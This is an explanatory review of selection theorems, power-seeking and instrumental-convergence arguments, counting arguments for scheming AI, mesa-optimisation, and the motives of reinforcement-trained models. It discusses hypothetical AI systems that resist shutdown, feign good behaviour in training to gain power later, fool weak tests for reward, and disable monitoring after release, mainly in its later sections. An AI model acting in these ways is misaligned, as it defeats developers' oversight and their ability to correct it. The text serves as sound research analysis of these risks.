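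There is little evidence about whether changing goals have this effect under gradient descent. In an informal test, a reader of the project trained networks on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. Some networks always had to output the sum of the digits, while others had to output a weighted sum whose weights changed during training and settled on the plain sum. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the activity inside the network changed, relative to the overall size of that activity. The relative change was about 0.68 for the fixed goal and 0.55 for the changing one, so the networks trained on changing goals seemed to keep the digits somewhat more separate. But there were only about four runs of each kind, some attempts with changing goals learned nothing, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure.

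The choice of measure is a serious problem. Q counts connections, but two strong connections between groups can carry signals that always cancel out, so the groups don't really affect each other. Researchers had reported that some modern networks become modular without anyone selecting for it. When some of the same researchers used a different measure, they found no more modularity than chance would produce.

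### Are modular networks easier to find?

Wentworth had also suggested a reason to expect modules even when goals don't change. He expected selection to settle on broad optima and argued that modular designs would have broader optima than others. If a module has many parameters but passes little information to the rest of the system, there should be many ways to change those parameters without changing what it passes on.

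He supported this with some calculus. Suppose a network's performance is best at certain values of two parameters, and that changing them by x and y reduces it by about

loss = ½(x² + y² + 2cxy).

Here c measures how strongly the parameters interact, meaning how much changing one alters the effect of changing the other. The curvature matrix is [[1, c], [c, 1]], and its determinant is 1 − c², which is largest when c is zero. Wentworth took a large determinant to indicate a broad optimum and concluded that weak interactions make an optimum broader.

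The formula actually points the other way. A large determinant means strong curvature, so performance falls off quickly. The area in which the loss stays below some small amount ε is

2πε / √(1 − c²),

which grows as the interaction gets stronger. With c = 0.9, it is about 2.3 times as large as with c = 0. If x rises by 1 and y falls by 1, the loss is 1 when c is zero but only 0.1 when c is 0.9, because the two changes nearly cancel. The region of good performance becomes long and narrow, but it has more room in it.

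Bushnaq raised this objection in a comment before he joined the modularity project. Wentworth replied that he might well have made a sign error, and that the whole argument could be exactly wrong. He had been picturing a broad optimum as roughly circular and a long, narrow one as small, and he suggested that he had held the wrong quantities fixed.

His conclusion does follow if we fix different quantities. The 1s in the matrix fix how much damage each parameter does when it alone changes. If we instead fix how far each parameter can move when the other is free to compensate, a stronger interaction narrows the region to a strip inside the same square. Its area shrinks in proportion to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the parameters within the region, so at r = 0.9, 44% of the original area remains. But the argument then needs a reason why evolution or training would hold those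 quantities fixed, and the calculus doesn't provide one.

Area may also be the wrong thing to measure. If mutations change x and y independently and are equally likely to raise or lower them, the term with c averages to zero, so the average damage doesn't depend on how strongly the parameters interact. Another reader of Wentworth's post doubted that biological modules exist to make mutations harmless. In animals, a small mutation can add an entire body segment, and this large change sometimes works.

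The modularity project later produced a different account of breadth. According to *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, breadth depends on how many independent features a network computes and how large they are. If a network has fewer independent features than parameters, its parameters can move in some directions without increasing the loss. For example, if the output depends only on the sum of two weights, one can rise while the other falls by the same amount. These weights interact as strongly as possible (c = 1), and the region of good performance extends indefinitely in that direction. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* describes the same connection between flat directions and parameters whose effects overlap.

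On this account, selection for breadth would favour networks with few independent features, which may or may not be modular. The team reported that modular solutions to the eight-pixel task seemed broader in early experiments, so Wentworth's conclusion could still be right for some tasks, but for a different reason.

### Probabilities for hidden states

The prediction about sequences has a much firmer basis. For example, a machine with two hidden states might print a sequence of As and Bs. It prints A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2. After each symbol it changes state with probability 0.1. Someone who sees only the symbols wants to predict the next one as well as possible.

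Let b be the probability that the machine is in state 1. The chance that the next symbol is A is then 0.8b + 0.3(1 − b). If the machine does print A, Bayes' rule and the possible change of state give a new value,

b′ = [0.9 · 0.8b + 0.1 · 0.3(1 − b)] / [0.8b + 0.3(1 − b)].

For B, the 0.8 becomes 0.2 and the 0.3 becomes 0.7. Starting from even odds, an ideal observer would proceed like this:

| Symbols so far | Probability of state 1 | Probability that the next symbol is A |
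|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55% |
| A | 68% | 64% |
| B | 28% | 44% |
| A, then B | 40% | 50% |
| B, then A | 51% | 55% |

The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order. An observer who only counted As and Bs would make the same prediction for both and so do slightly worse than possible. But an observer needs to remember only b, the belief state in this example, and can forget the sequence that led to it.

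In this example b can be calculated from the best prediction for the next symbol, so it could be calculated from the output of any network that predicted perfectly. Other processes require a network to carry information that its next prediction doesn't contain. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Suppose an observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the machine started sees 0 and then 1. The next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the digit after that is certain to be 0. If the observer sees 1 and then 0 instead, the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but a 0 will be followed by a 1, and a 1 will be followed by a random digit.

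A network that treated these two cases alike would predict the next digit just as well but later digits worse. To predict well throughout, a network therefore needs to keep all the information about the past that affects any future symbol, even if its training scores only one prediction at a time. This is a theorem for a *recurrent* network, which reads symbols one by one and remembers only its current internal state. That state must contain the information if the network's predictions are as good as possible.

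Shai and colleagues studied *transformers*, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer can reuse all the earlier symbols at every step, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as directly. The researchers still predicted that the belief states would be visible in its *residual stream*. For each position in the sequence, this is a list of numbers to which every layer adds its results.

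Their first process had three hidden states and three symbols. The possible beliefs about three states form a triangle, in which each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state. Repeated updating by Bayes' rule produces a specific set of points in this triangle. For this process, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and his colleagues could calculate the fractal from the process before examining any network.

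They trained a transformer on sequences from this process and recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream for every input. They then used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection of these numbers that matched the correct beliefs. The result closely resembled the fractal.

A flexible enough method can find a pattern in almost anything, so the researchers ran several checks. The fractal was missing at the start of training and appeared gradually. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the data, it worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched their inputs, the regression put every point near the middle of the triangle.

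In this process, though, different beliefs lead to different next-symbol predictions, so the transformer might have been representing only its predictions. Shai and his colleagues separated the two with a second process, which generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer contained the pattern of these beliefs, but it appeared when they combined the numbers from all the layers. Distances between the correct belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances in the network, while distances between next-bit predictions accounted for only 31%. This is the best evidence in the study that a transformer keeps information it will need only later.

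The network needs this information in some form, but the theory of optimal prediction doesn't guarantee that the layout will be simple. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the beliefs in a way that linear regression can find. So gradient descent happened to produce the simple layout in these cases.

Regression also can't establish that a transformer uses the beliefs to make its predictions. Shai and his colleagues acknowledged this, and said they had not found the part of the network that would do the updating. In a follow-up, *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski and colleagues argue that a small transformer's mechanism for combining information from earlier positions performs a restricted version of Bayesian updating, and that this restriction explains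 the shapes they found inside the network.

The processes in the 2024 study had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. A process that could produce English would need so many states that a belief about all of them couldn't fit into any real residual stream. A language model would have to compress it, and the theory doesn't yet establish what it would leave out. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for such a process either, so researchers would have no fractal to compare with the network.

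### Grid cells

In 2005 neuroscientists in Norway described cells in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is at regularly spaced places on the floor. These places form a grid of triangles. Rats can keep track of where they are from their own movements, and many neuroscientists think these *grid cells* help them do it.

In 2018, *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks to Perform Spatial Localization* and *Vector-Based Navigation Using Grid-Like Representations in Artificial Agents* reported that artificial networks trained on this task had developed similar cells. The results suggested that rats have these cells because any system under enough pressure to track its position would develop them.

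Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how general the result was in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and found that learning to track position was not enough to produce grid cells. Whether the cells appeared depended on particular choices by the researchers, including how they described position to the network during training.

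That choice is important because researchers often train the network to reproduce the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which is most active near one spot, rather than to output coordinates. The activity might be a simple bump that fades with distance, or a bump with a dip around it, which researchers can make by subtracting a wider bump from a narrow one.

Any such shape is a sum of waves of different lengths. If the narrow bump has width σ and the wider one has twice the variance and the same total volume, the strength of a wave with frequency k is

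e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−σ²k²).

The waves are strongest when σ²k² = 2 ln 2, which gives a wavelength of about 5.3σ. That is 64 centimetres if σ is 12 centimetres, and 128 centimetres if σ is 24 centimetres. A simple bump has only the first term, which is greatest when k is zero, so it has no preferred wavelength. A network with limited capacity can reproduce the place cells best by concentrating on the strongest waves, and waves of one length in different directions can add up to a triangular grid. The grid's spacing here comes from the target the researchers chose, not from the task of tracking position.

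Ben Sorscher and colleagues had developed a theory of this kind before the survey, and they replied to the survey in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Not in Trained Path Integrators* (2022). They argued that their theory already explained when grid cells should appear, and that the failures in the survey were therefore to be expected. If they are right, grid cells are a predictable result of certain training conditions. This is narrower than the claim that tracking position produces grid cells, and anyone who uses it to explain a rat's brain must show that the brain meets those conditions.

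Later papers kept looking for better conditions. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) tries to derive grid cells from a minimal set of constraints, and *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) gets grid-like patterns by adjusting how a network's activity changes as the agent moves. In 2023, Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and others proposed a training method that produced grids with several spacings, as in real brains. Another paper from that year reported that even when virtual agents developed grid cells, other cells tracked position.

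In all this work, researchers started from a structure that neuroscientists already knew and looked for training conditions that would produce it. Shimi had criticised work on selection theorems for going backwards in the same way. Shai and his colleagues worked in the other direction, choosing a process first. Bayes' rule then fixed where every belief should lie in the triangle, so they could not change the target to fit their results.

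Their prediction also concerned information that a network needs, because a recurrent network that confuses two belief states will eventually make a worse prediction than it could have made. A non-modular network, by contrast, can solve the eight-pixel task perfectly, and a network can track its position without grid cells, so something besides good performance has to favour modules and grid cells. Clune and his colleagues identified one such pressure for modules and tested it by adding and removing it.

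## Power-seeking theorems: from most possible goals to likely behaviour

Money, electricity and time would help an agent cure cancer, win chess tournaments or fill a warehouse with paperclips. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some such means are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is his version of the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's examples as preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. If he is right, an AI might resist being switched off even though nobody gave it a goal that includes survival.

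The thesis moves from what would be useful to agents to what they will do. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power depend on the third.

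### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move among a finite number of states, where the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Turner and his colleagues asked what optimal policies tend to do if we don't know the reward function.

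Suppose an agent can go left, which leads permanently to outcome a, or right, into a room where it can choose between b and c and then stay with its choice. If only one outcome has a reward, going right is best when the reward is on b or c, which is two of the three possible cases. The proportion is the same if the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, because the 10 is on b or c in four of the six possible orders.

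The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left strictly better than right, exchanging the rewards on a and b makes right better, because the agent can then get from b everything it could previously get from a. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many must favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They proved that if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, at least as many members of every orbit favour the first action as favour the second. A copy is the same pattern of possible futures with the states relabelled.

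They also defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't control it. It then converts the total to an average per step and averages that over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to another has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

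This matters for shutdown because these models often represent it as a single state with no exit. If there are 999 other states where a very patient agent could stay forever, and all the rewards differ, only one in 1,000 rearrangements of the rewards puts the highest one on shutdown. In Pac-Man, most reward functions likewise make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, although most look nothing like the game's score.

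However, the action that most goals favour can leave an agent with fewer options. One critic gave the example of a car that can't reverse on a one-way street with four parking places. If the best place is equally likely to be any of the four, three quarters of the possible goals favour driving on from the first place. But driving on gives up that place, which reduces a patient driver's POWER from 4/5 to 3/4 when rewards are random. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions, so anyone who applies the theorems has to check that the environment has the right structure.

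### Which goals arise

The proportion of possible goals that favour keeping options open can differ from the probability that an agent will have such a goal. Suppose the agent's designers want outcome a and succeed in putting the reward there 90% of the time, with the failures split evenly between b and c. Two of the three possible placements favour keeping options open, but only 10% of the agents they build will have a goal that does.

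The theorem also covers uncertainty about the reward, but this doesn't help. It then applies to rearrangements of the designers' whole distribution:

| Chance of reward on a | Chance on b | Chance on c | Chance that going right is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 95% |

Two of the three rows favour going right, as the theorem requires. The designers in the example are in the top row. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to occur than others. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that finding one without bad incentives may be hard.

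Shimi defended the count by comparing it with *smoothed analysis* in computer science. Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its slowest case. The simplex algorithm, which finds the best plan within a set of constraints, does badly by this standard because a few contrived problems take it exponentially long, yet it is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by adding a little random noise to each problem and averaging the running time. The average was modest even for the worst problem, because slow problems are so isolated that a small disturbance almost always produces a fast one.

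Shimi compared goals that don't encourage power-seeking to the slow problems. Such goals are rare and surrounded by goals that do encourage it, so anyone aiming for one is likely to miss. Computer scientists are glad to miss the slow problems, whereas AI developers would want to hit the rare goals. Shimi didn't claim to know how people choose goals, but he took this distribution of goals as a strong sign that avoiding power-seeking is hard.

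The comparison depends on what counts as a small disturbance. Spielman and Teng changed each number slightly, but a rearrangement can move the whole reward from a to b, which gives the agent a completely different goal. The comparison holds only if the errors that training actually makes are enough to turn a safe goal into a power-seeking one.

Whether they are enough depends on how the errors are related. Suppose developers want an AI to value shutdown at 10 and every alternative at 5, and training adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. If there is one alternative, it ends up above shutdown about once in 5,000 attempts. If there are a million alternatives with independent errors, the highest-valued one typically reaches about 9.9, and the chance that it beats shutdown is about 45%. But if the AI has learned a single attitude to all the alternatives,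 they share one error, and the chance is 1 in 5,000 again. Shimi's argument therefore works best for an AI that values its many options separately and searches through them thoroughly. It also needs the intended value of shutdown to be only modestly higher than that of the alternatives. Turner's theorem doesn't establish any of these conditions, because it doesn't model training.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

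Trained agents are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. The paper considers any decision-making procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if some rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A.

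A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the number is 1 meets this condition with n = 5, though it doesn't maximise anything. A rule that always chooses A can't be retargeted.

Turner and Tadepalli applied this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Suppose the reward depends on which items the player holds at the end, and there is a key in the first room and a sword further away. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for playing video games, never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards would make it leave. An algorithm that explores well enough will stay for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect better algorithms to be more retargetable and to tend more strongly to keep their options open.

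The prediction depends on whether the reward is for the move itself or for where the character ends up. Suppose the character has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down the ladder. If the reward is for the move, most reward functions favour one of the other four, and the character dies. Most reward functions over where it ends up favour going down the ladder, because the character can reach far more places if it stays alive. So one has to know which kind of goal a real system has before choosing between these predictions.

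Turner and Tadepalli described the step from their theorem to advanced AI as speculation. That step assumes that training gives an AI goals of its own, and that different rewards would give it different goals. They also listed cases in which their results would not be worrying, such as when an AI shares human interests. Retargetability can help developers too, because if they can aim a process at almost any goal, they can aim it at a good one, provided they know how to specify it.

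Turner later became more critical of the original theorem. In an online exchange about Turner's early work, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected that optimal policies are the wrong thing to study. The best arrangement of a person's neurons for having descendants would probably include enormous amounts of knowledge from birth, but this doesn't help predict what people do. Ngo compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which gives the same answers as skill in very simple cases but otherwise differs from it. He also suggested that training might produce rule-following agents much more easily than agents that plan for outcomes.

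At the time, Turner replied that understanding ideal agents was a sensible first step. He later added a note saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that ignoring him had been a serious error that made the work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems had interesting implications for an agent that plans with its own internal utility function. But applying them to a trained AI requires evidence that it has such a function, which the coherence theorems do not supply, and some idea of what the function contains. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli had already warned that training an agent on a reward does not ensure that it will try to maximise that reward.

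### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

Thorstad (2026) develops his criticism further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that the number of bad rearrangements is little evidence of how a particular agent will behave, because the agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or to rob, blackmail or murder her. Under most rearrangements of his values he would prefer one of the crimes, but it doesn't follow that he is lucky to be helpful. His upbringing and capacity to learn made those other values unlikely, however many of them there are.

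This is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability. It is weaker as reassurance about AI, because it works best for an agent that has already learned roughly the right values, and the dispute is about whether training will produce such an agent. Thorstad offers some evidence that it might. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not, on moral grounds. But an answer to a hypothetical question is limited evidence of what a model would do during a task, and the models that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested on actual tasks sometimes took forbidden shortcuts.

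Thorstad's Dreamland example shows a further problem with counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of 10,000 harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and can move around freely but never leave. If there are still 999 other places to stay, about 91% of the ways to rearrange rewards among the states now favour Dreamland. Accepting this result would mean that developers could make AI safe by giving it somewhere pleasant to count sheep. Alternatively, one could reply that a sensible agent would see the 10,000 states as nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad finds this reply plausible, but it gives up the original argument's assumption that we can rearrange rewards among states without asking how an agent would see them. The shared error in the shutdown example has the same effect.

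According to Thorstad, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent whose desires are chosen at random is biased only towards preserving options, preserving its current desires and leaving less to chance. Some of these biases may be small. For instance, suppose an agent can choose a, choose b, or toss a coin between c and d, and its desire for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is the best choice 29% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias, because an average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single one.

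Gallow also doubts that a bias towards keeping options open would lead an AI to disempower people. An AI with fewer people to deal with might have fewer options. And a tendency to preserve options doesn't imply a tendency to make them as secure as possible, which would be needed to justify taking control of everything.

An older theorem, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015, considers a single agent instead of counting goals. The agent's universe is divided into regions, and it values what happens in each and can move resources between them. If it would gain more by using the human region's resources elsewhere than it could possibly lose by stripping that region, its best plan will not leave the region alone. Thorstad objects that this is unsurprising for an agent that cares little about people, and that the theorem gives no reason to expect such an agent. Its designers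 could give the human region a large weight, and the agent might then bring resources in. The argument is valid, but the danger depends on the agent giving little weight to human welfare, which someone would have to establish separately.

### Counting schemers

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theorems to account for training. They considered all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of them. Those rewards barely constrain what a goal assigns to states the agent never visited, so many of the consistent goals assign high rewards to such states. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their approach excludes goals that training rules out, but it still requires an assumption about how likely each remaining goal is.

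Joe Carlsmith discussed a similar argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well in training because it expects this to give it power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or proving theorems, because behaving well in training would serve them all, whereas an AI that wants what its developers want needs a fairly specific goal. There seem to be many more possible schemers than honest models that perform equally well, so training might be expected to find one. Carlsmith put more weight on a looser version, which says that because there are so many ways to be a schemer, the possibility should be taken seriously unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He estimated the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers used ordinary methods to train sufficiently advanced models with goals.

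Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network has to learn a rule that gives a yes or no for each of the 1,024 settings of ten on-off switches, and it sees the right answer for 100 of them. There are 2⁹²⁴ rules that fit those examples, and only one is right about all the other settings. A rule chosen at random from them would do no better on new settings than a coin toss. Real networks routinely do much better, so training must strongly favour some rules over others. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting gives no evidence that AI will scheme. They also objected to assigning equal probabilities to possibilities merely because we can list them, since the result depends on how we divide up the list, which is also a problem for Dreamland. Turner, who had read a draft of their essay, also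 rejected the counting argument for scheming.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted the parameter settings that produce each rule, because training adjusts a network's parameters. Suppose a network has 30 on-off parameters. A simple rule that depends on only 10 of them leaves the other 20 free, so about a million settings produce it, while only one setting produces a rule that depends on all 30. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules, which tend to generalise, so it doesn't lead to the false prediction.

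This makes counting a usable method, but it doesn't show that schemers outnumber honest models. Suppose an honest model depends on 20 parameters and each kind of schemer on 30, because a schemer also needs the reasoning that connects good behaviour now with power later. There are then 1,024 settings that give the honest model for every one that gives a particular kind of schemer, so schemers would need about a thousand different goals to match the honest model's total. If a schemer needed only three more parameters, eight goals would be enough. Nobody knows the real numbers, and gradient descent may also be more likely to reach some settings than others for reasons unrelated to how many there are.

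Neural networks generalise well, which is good evidence that the biases of training matter much more than the number of rules that fit the data. It is weaker evidence against scheming. A network that has only memorised its examples does badly when researchers test it on new ones, but a schemer would do well on those tests for as long as it thought good behaviour was useful. To find out whether training tends to produce schemers, researchers need evidence about how networks form goals, which they can't get by counting possible goals.

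### Direction and size

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and defends part of Bostrom's thesis, that power is a convergent goal in some sense. But in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by power. If one action would give an AI a factory and another would give it a large sum of money, some goals favour the factory and others the money, so knowing that power is useful isn't enough to predict which the AI will choose. The thesis predicts more when one option is absolute or nearly absolute power, because that option would include what all the others offer. The argument is therefore most informative about very capable AI with few rivals, and much less informative about an assistant choosing between two ways to complete a task.

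*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid the question of which goals arise. It treats the possibility that people will override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal is, and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence, without a distribution over goals. But it concedes to Gallow that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict behaviour without its size. Suppose an AI expects to achieve something worth 100 to it if it keeps running, and there is a 2% chance that people will stop it. Removing that chance is worth 2. If the effort and risk of discovery involved in resisting amount to a loss of 3, the AI has a reason to resist but will do better to continue working.

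## Predicting the motives of trained AI systems from what training rewards

Whether an AI would resist being switched off depends partly on its *motives*, the outcomes it chooses its actions to bring about. Biologists usually have to guess what selection favoured in a wild animal. AI developers know more about what training rewards, because they choose the training tasks, write the programs that score the answers and can keep every score. They still disagree about what motives training produces.

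Most of the dispute concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the *reward*.

### When training produces a search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when a trained network would itself search for solutions. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for good network parameters. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below".

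The argument concerns two ways training can lead a system to good actions. Training can tune a separate habit for each situation, or it can build a search that the system runs whenever a new situation comes up. Habits are enough for noughts and crosses, but most chess games soon reach a new position, and the best chess programs in 2019 searched through possible moves.

Hubinger and colleagues measure this work in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. Suppose training has P bits to spend on N situations that all need different policies. It can spend f(x) of them on a search that supplies x bits whenever the system runs, and divide the rest among the situations. Each situation then gets

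(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P is 1,000 and a search of strength x costs 10x² bits to build, the best choices are these:

| Situations, N | Best strength of search, x | Bits per situation with that search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

With 10 situations, search is hardly worth having. With 1,000, training does best to spend everything on it.

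Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Real tasks have a lot in common, so habits work in more situations than the table suggests. Gradient descent also has to reach a search algorithm through small improvements, and a partly built one may be useless. But a search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A general method for solving mazes may take less space than a list of every turn in one very long maze, so training that favours simplicity might find the method even if that is the only maze used.

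Current language models often write out and compare several approaches before they act, so they already do some search at run time. It is much less clear whether one stable objective guides that search.

### Why the objective could be the wrong one

Training scores what a network does and has no direct access to the network's objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward. They would behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

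More varied mazes would separate those two, but variety isn't always enough. In another example, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward is for the light. The delay shows that the reward is for the light and not the press. But an agent that wants to press the button acts exactly like one that wants the light, so the reward can't favour either.

They also expected training to favour *proxies*, objectives that merely correlate with reward during training. A proxy can be simpler to represent and quicker to act on, and gradient descent may find it first because it needs less supporting machinery. For example, a cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner cleans well until it discovers that it can vacuum up the soil in a potted plant instead.

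I find the simplicity argument less convincing for language models than for robots like this one. A model trained on billions of pages already has a concept of what its users want, so an objective that refers to that concept may be easy to learn.

### Contraception

Humans are the best-known case of a proxy replacing the thing selected for. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but people want food, company and sex, and many use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues suggest why selection would have produced such wants. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain. Early humans also had no way to learn that genes existed.

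Quintin Pope objected to arguments of this kind in a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He pointed out that evolution shapes the genome, which sets up the brain's learning machinery and internal rewards, and the person then learns from experience. Gradient descent adjusts a network's connections directly, so Pope thought it was closer to learning within one lifetime than to evolution.

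He also denied that humans were trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. A woman who uses contraception today grew up with supermarkets and pharmacies. She and her distant ancestor are more like two networks with the same starting design trained on different data than like one network before and after release.

Pope's objections seriously weaken the analogy as a way to predict what happens when developers release a trained system. But they don't refute the more modest point that strong selection for one result can produce agents that pursue different ones. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more than this, and warned that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

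A language model can read about rewards, scoring programs and AI training, so unlike early humans, it can represent what it is being selected for. The model could then aim at reward directly or behave well for strategic reasons.

### Three motives behind one passing score

Suppose a company trains three coding models. One task is to write a program that sorts invoices by date, and the reward is 1 if the program passes ten hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. The first model wants the invoices sorted. The second wants a high score. The third wants influence after its release, for some purpose of its own, and expects training to alter it if it scores badly. All three write the same working program, so each gets a reward of 1.

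A basic rule for reinforcement learning then changes each model's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s),

where R is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. That direction can differ between the models, because they arrive at the program by different computations. But R is the same for all three, so the score favours none of them.

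The company can tell some motives apart by changing the task. Suppose the file is damaged, so no program can sort the invoices, but a program that quits early and reports success will pass the tests.

| Situation | Wants the task done | Wants a high score | Wants influence later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound tests in training | Writes the program | Writes the program | Writes the program |
| Damaged file and tests that are easy to fool | Reports the problem, reward 0 | Fools the tests, reward 1 | Fools the tests, reward 1 |
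| After release, an unguarded chance to disable monitoring, with no effect on any score | Leaves it alone | Has no reason to take it | Takes it if this serves its purpose |

If the company doesn't notice the cheating, a task like the one in the second row makes matters worse by rewarding the two models the company doesn't want. No training task can distinguish between those two as long as a high score is the best route to influence. The situation in the third row arises only after the company has released the model.

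Predicting which motive a model will have therefore requires something besides the rewarded behaviour. One consideration is what the model was like beforehand. The order of training may matter too, since a model that is already conscientious when it first meets a scoring program may earn nearly full reward and have little reason to change. Ease of learning is another. The third model needs a long-term purpose and an understanding of how training affects it, while the second needs only to recognise what scores well. (Counting the possible long-term purposes doesn't settle this, for reasons given in the discussion of schemers.)

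### Does a rewarded model want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we should not usually expect reinforcement learning to produce *reward optimisers*, defined as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimiser trained with rewards for eating pizza would rather receive the reward and no pizza than the pizza and no reward.

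On this view, reward changes the network. When the coding model passes the tests, the update strengthens whatever computations led to the program, including any about invoices. A desire for reward would get stronger only if it was already influencing the model's actions.

This is a good objection to inferring a motive directly from the reward, but it doesn't rule out a model being motivated by reward. Turner later limited the claim to a family of common training algorithms that adjust the policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. But an algorithm that does no planning can still train a network that plans, and that network might plan to get reward. The coding model's training data probably included text about scoring programs, and on a task with weak tests, thinking about the score can earn the reward.

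Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a more general account, the behavioral selection model, in late 2025. They ask which patterns of thought would cause training to preserve those patterns. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, lists three kinds of motivation. Fitness-seekers want reward, or to be selected, for its own sake. Schemers want the same things as a means to long-term power. Kludges are collections of narrower motives that happened to be rewarded in training, such as writing the expected answers into a program or flattering the user.

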